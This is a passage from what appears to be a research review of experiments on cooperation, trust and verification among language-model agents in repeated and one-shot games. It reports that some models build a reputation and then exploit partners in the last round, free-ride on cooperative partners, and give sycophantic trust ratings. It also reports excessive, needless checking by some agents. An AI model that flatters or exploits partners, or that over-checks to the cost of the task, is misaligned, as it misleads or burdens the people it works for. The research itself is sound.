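The same calculation gives Opus 68 percent with its own mix and 49 percent with Haiku's. When both models face the same mix, the gap is between 12 and 17 points. This correction is rough, since some partners cooperated more with Opus because Opus had cooperated with them, but it suggests that the opponents account for about half of the difference.

A worked example shows how far one fixed way of playing can move the score. Take an agent with Opus's two rates, 92.8 percent after cooperation and 4.5 percent after defection, and suppose that it opens by cooperating and then reacts only to its partner's last move. From the second round on, it cooperates about 93 percent of the time with a constant cooperator and about 5 percent with a constant defector. Against a copy of itself, if p is the probability that each player cooperates in one round, the probability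 in the next round is

0.928p + 0.045(1 − p) = 0.045 + 0.883p

This gives a cooperation rate of 100 percent in the first round, 92.8 in the second, 86.4 in the third and 59 in the tenth, with an average of 76 percent over the ten rounds. In a longer game, the rate would drift towards 0.045/(1 − 0.883), or 38 percent. Both copies start by cooperating, but each defects without provocation about 7 percent of the time, and the other then almost always retaliates. The same agent could appear in a league table at 93, 76, 38 or 5 percent, depending on which of its cooperation rates the table reports.

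### Types of player

Affonso uses the two conditional rates to sort the models into types. A strict reciprocator cooperates more than 60 percent of the time after its partner cooperates and less than 10 percent after its partner defects. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash fit this description. An unconditional defector, such as GPT-5 Nano, cooperates less than 20 percent of the time after its partner cooperates and less than 10 percent after its partner defects. Unusually, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more after its partner defected (22.2 percent) than after its partner cooperated (14.3 percent), so a partner could exploit it by defecting.

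Affonso labels three Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they cooperate less than 3 percent of the time after a defection, and compares them to grim trigger. GPT-4.1 meets the same thresholds, but the table lists it as a strict reciprocator. The comparison to grim trigger also needs other evidence, because the cooperation rate after a defection can't distinguish grim trigger from tit-for-tat.

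### The last round

When both players know which round is last, theory predicts that they will defect in every round, but according to Affonso, people usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the final round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 41 of 72 final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 percent of the time in round nine, then defected in all 61 of its final rounds. Affonso interprets Opus's behaviour as cooperation for its own sake and Gemini's as reputation-building followed by exploitation.

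Gemini's sudden drop shows that its choices depend on the round number. Opus's result is harder to interpret, because the agent in the worked example ignores the round number and would still cooperate with its copy 59 percent of the time in round ten. Opus may value cooperation, or it may keep reciprocating without taking into account that the game is about to end. Affonso acknowledges that the experiment can't rule out the second explanation.

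Other experiments suggest that last-round behaviour depends on the partner as well as the model. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds against scripted partners. A "generous" partner always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, while an "extortionate" one cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating and exploited it the rest of the time. The model also received a description of the partner's reputation. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, so the Gemini 3 family does not defect in every last round, as Affonso's data alone might suggest.

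Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested models of different sizes from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family in a public goods game. The models cooperated more when the end was uncertain than when they knew the number of rounds, as theory would suggest, but they didn't defect in the last round even when the prompt pointed it out. Their contributions stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, whereas people's declined. By contrast, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large drifted towards defection near the end of ten-round games.

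### One-shot defection and four remedies

Tewolde and colleagues instead started with four games that the agents play only once: the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the simultaneous trust game and the traveller's dilemma. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played every match-up three times, making more than 50,000 decisions.

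In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both players earn that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other player earns the lower price minus $2. Two players who name $5 earn $5 each, but either could earn $6 by naming $4 instead. The same incentive to undercut exists at $4 and at $3, so players who expect each other to reason this way end up at $2. The game therefore tests several steps of reasoning, while the prisoner's dilemma needs only one.

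Without any further arrangement, the five newer models almost always defected, usually 100 percent of the time. GPT-4o, released in 2024, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20 percent of the time in the public goods game. Some of this cooperation came from confusion. In several cases GPT-4o identified the action with the higher payoff whatever the others did, then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

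Tewolde and colleagues then added the four arrangements that can, in theory, support full cooperation. In the repeated games, the agents saw the last three rounds. They tested reputation in two forms, one showing only the partner's recent games and the other also showing the games of the partner's former partners. For mediation and contracts, each agent first proposed a mediator or a contract, and the agents then voted on which to use. The results are average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation.

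| Arrangement | Equal shares of all six models | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, former partners' games too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation did badly even though repetition, which also relies on past behaviour, did fairly well. Under reputation, 58 percent of the models' written justifications mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, so they did not reward a good record as the theory requires. Showing them more of the history made the results worse. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that agents find a contract easier to use because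 it states the new incentives outright, whereas they have to work out what a record of past games implies.

Tewolde stresses that the ranking applies to these particular versions of each arrangement. The agents could vote on a contract, for example, but had no way to agree on how to judge a partner's record. It is also uncertain whether repetition or mediation ranks higher, because their margins of error (0.14 and 0.08) overlap.

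Contracts brought the group closest to full cooperation, but the models did not share the gains equally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The group average does not show this difference, which a company choosing an agent would want to know about.

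Replicator dynamics, in which models that earn more gain a larger share of the population, widened the gap between no arrangement and the three arrangements for which the researchers could calculate these dynamics. Without an arrangement, GPT-4o's occasional cooperation died out and the average fell to 0.02. With one, the models that reliably cooperated took over and the average rose almost to 1. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B fell from the second-highest payoff to the second-lowest because the mix of partners around it changed.

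This procedure changes only the models' shares of the population, not the models themselves, so a score of 1.00 describes a population from which the weaker players have largely disappeared. That may be realistic for a market in which customers abandon agents that earn little. The scores with equal shares would be more useful to a platform that has to admit every agent.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

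Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 69 percent of the time in Affonso's experiments, and Gemini 3 Flash 57 percent. Both models almost never cooperated in the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues. Since both studies tested these models, the choice of models can't be the main reason for the difference.

Repetition explains much of the difference between the two studies, since early cooperation can raise a player's total payoff in Affonso's ten-round games but not in a one-shot game. When Tewolde and colleagues repeated their games, Claude's rescaled payoff rose from 0.11 to 0.62, and the two Gemini versions' payoffs rose to 0.63 and 0.65, so these models cooperated in repeated games in both studies. The opponents also differed, as Affonso's frontier models played fixed programs, including one that always cooperated, while Tewolde and colleagues' models played one another.

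The instructions may account for the rest. Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points. Affonso used no system prompt (the standing instruction that usually tells a model what to aim for) and did not run the planned tests of different goals at scale. A comparison of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas suggests that prompts matter. Tewolde and colleagues found that GPT-4o cooperated in about half of them, but Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, recorded 95 cooperative choices out of 100 from the same model. The number of rounds can't explain that gap, but the instruction to maximise points could, as could the request to reason step by step, which Tewolde and colleagues also gave to GPT-4o. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to run the same model with each instruction on its own.

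The choice of models still matters when researchers make general claims about "language models". *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with several open models. People cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent when partners changed. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions. When partners changed, Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent. A researcher could have concluded that language models nearly always cooperate by testing only Qwen and Gemma, or that they never do by testing only GPT-5 Nano.

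A small change in what agents know can also lead them to cooperate in a one-shot game. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the experimenters told each model how similar its partner was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. This pattern makes sense for an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's. If the score is the probability s that both players make the same choice, then in the purchasing agents' game cooperating earns 2s on average and defecting earns s + 3(1 − s), or 3 − 2s, so such an agent should cooperate once s exceeds 75 percent.

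But according to Tewolde, it made little difference to the models whether the score reflected a meaningful comparison or an arbitrary one, and they tended to overestimate how similar they were to others. An untrustworthy partner could exploit this by claiming to be a near-copy.

### What a longer memory does

In theory, agents need some memory to reciprocate, and more memory should do no harm. Liu and colleagues tested this with seven open models that played copies of themselves in the same four games. After each round there was a 99 percent chance of another, up to 500 rounds. The experimenters varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80, and told the agents to maximize their long-term reward.

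Most of the models defected most of the time when they could see no past rounds, and showing them one or two usually raised cooperation sharply. With longer histories, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds, and in 21 percent when it could see 80. Google's Gemma-3-12B dropped from 51 to 10 percent in the trust game. But in the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round once they could see any history, and Llama-3.3-70B did the same in the public goods game.

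To test whether long prompts were confusing the models, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the models were reacting to the defections in the record. This fits the worked example, in which occasional defections and a low rate of forgiveness gradually reduce cooperation. A longer record shows the agents more past defections, which gives them more reasons to retaliate.

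When Liu and colleagues paired an agent that could see two rounds with one that could see 80, the one that could see 80 usually cooperated less. In the trust game, the gap between two copies of Llama-4-Scout was 28 points. They also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. Its cooperation in the trust game with 80 rounds visible then rose from 35 to 100 percent, although the examples did not include that game. The training may have taught the model to cooperate as well as to think ahead, because 98 percent of the examples ended in a cooperative choice.

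The practical lesson depends on how much history an agent sees. Tewolde and colleagues varied the visible history between two and four rounds and found no effect on repeated play, and Affonso's games end after ten rounds. A purchasing agent with a month of correspondence is closer to the 80-round condition, where the short experiments would have overestimated how much some models cooperate.

### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

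A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. In 2025 several researchers reported that such models cooperate less than non-reasoning models. Li and Shirado compared the two kinds in one-shot games, with 100 trials each. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reported free-riding by reasoning models in public goods games. The table compares Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma results with the comparable pairs in Affonso's ten repeated dilemmas.

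| Models compared | Game | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | One-shot | 95% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | One-shot | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | One-shot | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | One-shot | 100% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Repeated | 31% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off and on | Repeated | 40% | 39% |
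| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | Repeated | 29% | 27% |

The two large drops come from comparisons between separately released models, which may differ in their training as well as in whether they reason. When the experimenter switched reasoning on or off within the same model, cooperation was at most four points lower with reasoning on. In DeepSeek's pair, cooperation in the one-shot game had little room to fall, because V3 hardly cooperated even without reasoning.

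Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason by splitting the public goods decision into steps. Its cooperation rate fell from 96 percent with one step to 33 percent with fifteen. The model stayed the same, so the added steps must have caused the drop. But they may have done more than give the model time to think. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", which gave the model a goal as well as a method.

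In a repeated version, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 into groups of four for ten rounds. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. But groups of only o1 averaged 740 points, against 3,932 for groups of only GPT-4o, and in evenly mixed groups cooperation fell from about 58 percent to below 50. Choosing a model is therefore also a social dilemma, because a company could do better by switching to o1, but every company would do worse if all of them switched.

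Tewolde and colleagues found a weaker link between reasoning and defection in newer models. Gemini 3 Flash defected in one-shot games whether its reasoning was on or off, and Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model, also defected. The researchers speculate that developers now train all their models on written reasoning, so a model may have learned to calculate its advantage even when it doesn't write out its reasoning before answering.

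De Melo and colleagues add that average cooperation rates can hide the effects of reasoning. In the 20-round games, three older models without reasoning cooperated between 43 and 57 percent of the time, and three newer reasoning models between 52 and 57 percent. The newer models distinguished more sharply between partners. They cooperated 18 percent of the time with extortionate partners and 91 percent with generous ones, compared with 74 percent with generous partners in the experiment with the older models.

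De Melo and colleagues also used a control that other studies could adopt, the "harmony game", in which cooperation pays more whatever the partner does. A player that understands the rules has no reason to defect, yet the older models cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, while the newer ones always did. Some of the older models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore have come from misreading the game rather than from any attitude towards the partner. The comparison is still between generations of models, and the experimenters asked only the newer models to explain each move in the main runs, which may have affected how they played.

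The memory experiments show that reasoning can also lead a model to defect when lasting cooperation would pay more. With 80 past rounds visible and another round almost certain, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100 percent of the time when it had to answer immediately and 7 percent when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues selected the game in which each model showed the largest effect, so this is an extreme case, but the model and the game were the same in both conditions. The written reasoning often listed the partner's past defections, and each one gave the model another argument for retaliating.

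## Experiments on trust and suspicion

A cooperation rate does not show whether an agent trusts its partner, so researchers use three more direct measures. They can ask the agent how much it trusts its partner, or observe how much it puts at risk or how much it pays to check the partner's work. For example, a purchasing agent that trusts another company's agent might say so, pay a deposit towards a joint order, or skip the phone call that would confirm a price.

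All three measures can mislead, because the agent may say what its partner wants to hear, pay the deposit out of generosity, or skip the call just to save money.

### Asking agents and watching them invest

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, compared what models said about a partner with what they did. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025, always pairing a model with a copy of itself. One copy tried to win the other's trust, and the researchers measured the effect.

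The researchers built trust in three ways. Sometimes the two copies made small talk for three turns each. Sometimes the researchers wrote the small talk themselves, as a chat between gaming partners or a therapy session, and inserted it into the record as if it had happened. They also changed the system prompt to describe the partner as, for example, a trusted confidant or a more experienced model to learn from. Including variants and some combinations of system prompts with small talk, there were 24 treatments, none of which gave the agent real evidence that its partner was reliable.

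After each treatment, the researchers took one of three measurements:

- **Questionnaire.** Rempel's trust scale, which psychologists designed for people in close relationships, has 18 questions about a partner's dependability, predictability and the faith one has in them. The partner asked them in the first person, for example "Do I behave in a consistent manner?", and the model answered on a scale from 1 to 7.
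- **Investment.** The model played 12 games about sharing or investing money, each with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000.
- **Persuasion.** The partner argued against an answer the model had given earlier, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere or which of two politicians had done more good. The argument was word for word the same in every treatment, so only the small talk or the system prompt could make it more convincing.

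After small talk alone, GPT-4o gave much higher ratings on questions about faith, while DeepSeek's ratings barely changed. All the strategies made the models easier to persuade, but their effect on investment depended on the sum at stake. When the system prompt cast the models as pupils and the partner also made small talk, the models changed their yes-or-no answers 25 percentage points more often than without any treatment, but the share of the $100,000 budget they invested was 9 percentage points smaller.

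The 2026 conference version gives the rank correlations between the measures. A value of 1 means two measures put the 24 treatments in the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Parts of the questionnaire with one another | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Investment at different budgets | 0.18 to 0.52 |
| The two persuasion tasks | 0.88 |
| Questionnaire and investment | −0.54 to −0.04 |
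| Questionnaire and persuasion | −0.34 to 0.13 |
| Investment and persuasion | −0.26 to −0.04 |

Buyl and colleagues conclude that asking models about trust may be misleading. The data support this conclusion better than they support a truly negative relationship between different kinds of measure. With 24 treatments, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.4 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance. Only two of the 21 correlations between different kinds of measure are that strong, and about one would be expected by chance. But there is no sign of the clear positive correlation that a useful questionnaire would produce, and that Kovacs and colleagues found between people's survey answers and the money they sent.

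Buyl and colleagues offer sycophancy, the habit of telling others what they want to hear, as one possible explanation. When a friendly partner asks whether it is dependable, saying yes is polite and risks nothing, whereas investing risks a loss. They also suggest that trust depends on what is being entrusted, much as a person may trust a friend with a secret but not with money.

The design may also have weakened the correlations. Each score is an average over three models that reacted differently. GPT-4o and Gemini reported more faith after small talk, while DeepSeek invested less when the stakes were high, so a negative correlation between the averages might not hold for any single model. Some of the investment games also measure something other than trust. In one, the partner simply asks for money, and another is the dictator game, which measures generosity.

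Willingness to gamble can also look like trust, and *Social Priors* (2026) controls for it. The paper compared versions of a model exposed to either favourable or unfavourable descriptions of people who use AI. In a trust game with a partner who had repaid the model ten times, the "unfavourable" version sent $7.30 if the partner was an unspecified person but only $3.70 if the partner used an AI assistant. The "favourable" version sent about $8.60 to both. The experimenters then attributed the same repayment record to a random device. The two versions sent almost the same amount, $9.00 and $8.90, so they differed in their trust in people, not their appetite for risk.

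In the same experiment, both versions sent nothing to partners who had exploited the model in three exchanges. After ten such exchanges, the favourable version sent $4.30, which is strange because the longer record gave it more reason to keep its money.

### Newer models and stated trust

The models that Buyl and colleagues tested are now old, and no one seems to have directly repeated the experiment on current ones. The closest study is *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), which asked models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm for 27 tasks, then compared the ratings with the models' choices between the two. For most models, the ratings favoured one and the choices favoured the other. But some of the models it tested, such as Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, are also old, and none of the models was judging a partner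 it had dealt with.

Stated trust looks more useful when an agent can see how a partner has behaved. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models saw past answers from four peers and had to identify the most reliable peer. On the easier of two tests, most models were right more than 90 percent of the time. On the harder test, two small Qwen models were right 40 to 53 percent of the time, still well above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

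Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* that agents can identify a reliable partner without acting on that knowledge. They had five agents negotiate a series of 20 projects, each of which needed four votes out of five. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each game, the agents gave one another trust scores between 0 and 1, much as agents did in Shi and colleagues' games with promises. Agents carried only these scores over to the next game.

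By the fifth game in the main setting, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in at least 82 percent of their assessments. When an offer was good enough to accept, they were 9 to 40 percentage points more likely to vote for it if they trusted the proposer than if they distrusted it. Stated trust was more closely linked to behaviour here than in the study by Buyl and colleagues, although these agents could see their own scores when they voted.

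However, the scores led to more deals only after the researchers told the agents how to use them. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in agreement for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, in groups with one hard bargainer, three agents that were more flexible, and the saboteur.

| Trust scores | Advice on using them | Agreements |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 45.5% |
| The agents' own | No | 45.0% |
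| All fixed at 0.5 | Yes | 49.0% |
| Random | Yes | 55.5% |
| The agents' own | Yes | 68.5% |

The advice helped much less when the scores were fixed or random, so the agents' own scores must have contained useful information. In another condition, Sarker and colleagues gave advised agents the scores that agents had formed without advice. Agreement reached 61.5 percent, so most of the improvement came from using the scores better rather than forming better ones. Without advice, agents often trusted a proposer but still rejected an acceptable deal, hoping for a better one. The effect also varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash formed the most accurate scores, but the advice did not significantly increase its agreements.

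### Paying to check

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by what an agent stops spending resources on. Four agents must enter a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent gets one arithmetic puzzle, whose answer is one part of the password. For the other three puzzles, it sees only who has endorsed an answer, not the answer itself.

In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently, or volunteer a complete password. If the password is right, all the surviving agents escape and keep their remaining coins. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random.

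Skipping a check is therefore a bet. Suppose an agent with four coins doubts only D's part of the password. If it volunteers at once, it keeps all four coins when D is right and loses everything when D is wrong. If it checks first and escapes in the next round, it keeps three, so checking is worthwhile only if the chance that D is right is below 75 percent. If nobody else volunteers in the meantime, an agent that checks also runs a one-in-four risk of elimination, which lowers the threshold to about 56 percent.

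A, B and C are copies of the model under test. D follows a script, so the experimenter decides when it gives a wrong answer. The others never learn directly that D was wrong, so they have to infer it from conflicting endorsements or from the death of a volunteer.

The number of checks alone would confuse trust with caution, because some models check a great deal whoever their partners are. Chen therefore compares each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasons normally within a game but remembers nothing from earlier games. Trust is the fall in checking when the model can remember that D has always been right. GPT-5.1 made 2.80 checks per game without memory and 0.42 with it:

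(2.80 − 0.42) / 2.80 = 85 percent

These figures must be totals for the three copies, since some models averaged more than the four checks that one agent could afford.

| Model | Checks, no memory | Checks, D always right | Change | Checks, D wrong in game 1 | Share aimed at D, no memory | Share aimed at D, after that failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
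| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

### Whom suspicion hits and how long it lasts

When teammate D failed in the first game and was right in the next ten, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed far more of their checks at D. The two Claude models kept spreading their checks over the whole team, including teammates that had never made a mistake. On a real project, the Claude pattern would let one unreliable agent add work for everyone, because the others would check good work as well.

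Checking also increased again when D failed after a good start. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus averaged 2.51 checks in the games where D was right, compared with 1.33 when D never failed. Later failures had a more lasting effect on GPT-5.1 than early ones. In the last three games, it aimed 92 percent of its checks at D if the two failures had come in games four and five, and 82 percent if they had come in games one and two. Opus showed the opposite pattern, with 39 percent after the later failures and 55 percent after the early ones, perhaps because D had started well.

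The timing of failures mattered even when their number was the same. Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at D when D failed in games one and two, but only 24 percent when D failed in games one and five. For Opus, the shares were 53 and 37 percent. Chen suggests that the cause is the running summary that carries the agents' memories from game to game. Two failures in a row form a clearer pattern than two separate ones, so they are easier to summarise as "D is unreliable".

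A simple calculation supports the view that the agents did more than count failures. Suppose an agent starts with no idea how reliable D is, and after each game estimates the chance of a right answer as (right answers + 1) / (games + 2). Over the games in which D was right, the agent's average estimate would be 58 percent with the early pair of failures and 61 percent with the separated pair. That gap is too small to explain why Sonnet's share more than doubled. The agents may not have noticed every failure, though, and two in a row may have been easier to notice.

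Clustering the failures changed the target of the checks but barely changed their number. Sonnet made 2.13 checks per game after the early pair and 2.11 after the separated pair, while Opus made 2.23 and 2.27. Not every cluster drew a larger share of checks to D than separate failures did. When the pair came in games four and five, Opus aimed only 27 percent of its checks at D, although this average includes the three games before the first failure.

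### Why the heaviest checker scored worst

An agent's score is the number of coins it keeps if it escapes alive, and zero otherwise. GPT-5.1 had the highest score in all six scenarios, from 3.80 coins when D was always right to 2.60 when D failed three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash always had the lowest, between 0.69 and 1.17.

Flash lost coins to both checks and deaths. With a reliable D, its 5.69 checks cost the three copies about 1.9 coins each, which would have left them with 2.1 each if they had all escaped. They averaged 0.86, so deaths cost them roughly another 1.2. In the scenarios with failures, only 44 percent of Flash's agents survived, compared with 84 percent of GPT-5.1's. Flash was rarely wrong about the password but seldom tried one, and 99 percent of its agents' deaths occurred because nobody volunteered.

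Flash checked slightly less than its memoryless version did, so it would be misleading to call it suspicious of D. It is cautious in general, and a good record reduces its checking only a little.

Chen concludes that forcing agents to check one another as much as possible would not make them safe. That holds where delay is dangerous, as in this game, where an agent's life is at risk in every round without a volunteer. D was also wrong in at most three games out of eleven. If mistakes were more common or delay less dangerous, the heavy checker might do better. Even in this game, the ranking of the other models changed as D became less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.1 when D was always right, with 3.79 coins, but fell to 1.92 after two early failures, while Sonnet fell only from 3.08 to 2.71.

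### Whether less checking means more trust

A model might check less because it has learned that checks are expensive. Chen replies that such a model would check less whatever D did, whereas these models checked more after D failed. GPT-5.1 did, but Sonnet made 2.20 checks per game with a perfect D and 2.19 after D failed early. Sonnet's total rose clearly only when D failed in the middle of the run. The share of checks Sonnet aimed at D after two failures in a row is better evidence that it responded to D's record.

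Chen's measure also mixes trust in D with trust in the rest of the team. Without memory, GPT-5.1 aimed 7 percent of its 2.80 checks per game at D, or about 0.20. With a reliable D, it aimed 14 percent of its 0.42 checks at D, or about 0.06. Checks on D fell by only 0.14 per game, while total checks fell by 2.38, so about 94 percent of what the measure counts as trust in D came from fewer checks on other copies of GPT-5.1. Those copies had good records too, so the drop may well reflect trust, but mostly in the team. The reaction to failure was more specific to D. After D's early mistake, GPT-5.1 checked D 0.56 times per game, nearly three times as often as without memory.

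The memoryless baseline rules out natural caution as an explanation, but an agent that remembers earlier games may have learned about the game as well as its teammates. For example, it may have learned that the team usually escapes in one round, or that somebody always volunteers. One Opus agent said it stopped checking because of a "perfectly reliable coordination pattern", which could refer to the teammates or the game. To separate the two, an experimenter could let agents remember earlier games but give them new teammates each time. If checking still fell, experience of the game would be a better explanation than trust.

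The samples are also small. Chen ran each model five times with a reliable D and ten times in each scenario with failures. The runs with a reliable D varied in length, which makes their averages harder to compare with the others. Chen describes GPT-5.4 Mini's fall in checking as statistically significant in the main text but as not significant in the appendix. The puzzles involve one- and two-digit arithmetic, so checking always gives a clear answer, and D never tries to win back the others' trust. A purchasing agent that checks a supplier's reputation can't count on a clear answer, and the supplier may try to regain its trust.

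### Trust when messages are corrupted

An agent can also trust too much. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which this can lose the agent points. Groups of five agents played a stag hunt, which succeeds if at least three of them choose stag. Each stag hunter earns 4 points if the hunt succeeds and 0 if it fails, while hunting hare always earns 2. The agents choose in turn, and each sees the choices that others have reported so far.

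The experimenters secretly made some agents "corrupted". Whenever a corrupted agent made a choice, the software reversed it and had the model write a new justification for the reversed choice. The other agents saw the reversed choice, which also counted in the hunt. The experimenters recorded the original choices, so they could calculate whether the hunt would have succeeded without the reversal.

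| Corrupted agents | Success by original choices | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the collapse comes directly from the software reversing the agents' choices. If all five agents choose stag and the software reverses four of those choices, only one stag hunter is left and the hunt fails. An experimenter who looked only at the outcome would conclude that cooperation had broken down, although the agents' own choices had changed much less.

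The uncorrupted agents' scores give a rough measure of misplaced trust. When four agents were corrupted, the uncorrupted ones averaged 1.44 points per turn, 0.56 less than they would have earned by always hunting hare. They lost those points by continuing to count on partners whose stag choices the software kept reversing.

Believing false reports did not cause the agents' mistake. The reports misrepresented what the corrupted agents had chosen but correctly showed what would count in the hunt, so an agent that relied on them fully would have hunted hare more often. The agents did respond to the reports to some extent, and across the experiments they were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag if all the earlier reports were of stag than if none were.

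The agents may have kept hunting stag partly because they were prompted to help the group reach the best outcome, and not only out of trust. Liu, Dalton and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not reveal any internal trust. They also had no five-agent games without corruption for comparison. To isolate trust in messages, they propose corrupting the reports but not the actual choices.

### Calibration

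Flash's constant checking and the stag hunters' losses are both failures of calibration. An agent's trust is calibrated if it relies on a partner to the degree justified by the partner's reliability and the consequences of a mistake. The right amount of checking therefore depends on the task as well as the partner.

Suppose a purchasing agent can check a partner's supplier list for $30, and an error on the list would cost $1,000. The agent should check if the chance of an error is above 3 percent. If it starts with no idea how reliable the partner is and finds no errors, it estimates the chance of an error after n lists as 1/(n + 2), by the same rule as for D. It should check the first 32 lists and then stop. If an error would cost only $100, it should stop after two. This calculation leaves out the value of what the agent learns from early checks about later lists. Still, it shows why we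 can't tell from a count of checks whether an agent trusts its partner too much or too little.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) measured calibration by comparing agents' decisions with the best possible ones. In each of its 324 scenarios, an agent makes three decisions in a row about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over. The prompt gives all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the option with the lowest expected cost at each step. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 97 percent of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 57 to 82 percent.

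Many of their mistakes were unnecessary tests. Testing the partner was not the best first move in 32 scenarios, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, the test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. More than half of the unnecessary tests had no value, because no result could have changed what the agent should do next. Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 8 of 42 cases.

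Sonnet 5's behavior shows why Chu and Huang consider the frequency of checks a poor measure of trust. The model readily paid for tests but missed chances to learn about a partner through ordinary work. In one scenario, an agent could reserve the routes suggested by two advisers or rely on one adviser alone. Reserving both cost slightly less at first (1.837 against 1.860) but revealed only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was any good, which lowered the expected cost over all three steps from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet reserved both. In seven pairs of scenarios that offered similar information either through work or through a paid test, it bought the test all seven times and never chose the informative work.

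An agent can also react to evidence in the right direction and still be badly calibrated. In a contract scenario, the best policy was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance-based contract after a failure. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the performance-based contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. Both would have passed a test that checked only whether they were more cautious after a failure.

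Better information about partners did not eliminate the models' mistakes. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang told the models the exact probability that each partner was reliable, given everything that had happened so far. Haiku corrected six of its eight earlier mistakes but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six but made three new ones. Like the negotiators studied by Sarker and colleagues, these models needed more help deciding what to do about their partners than judging them. Even Sol's near-perfect result comes from scenarios that state every probability and cost, which a purchasing agent would have to estimate itself.

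## Experiments that compare promises with actions

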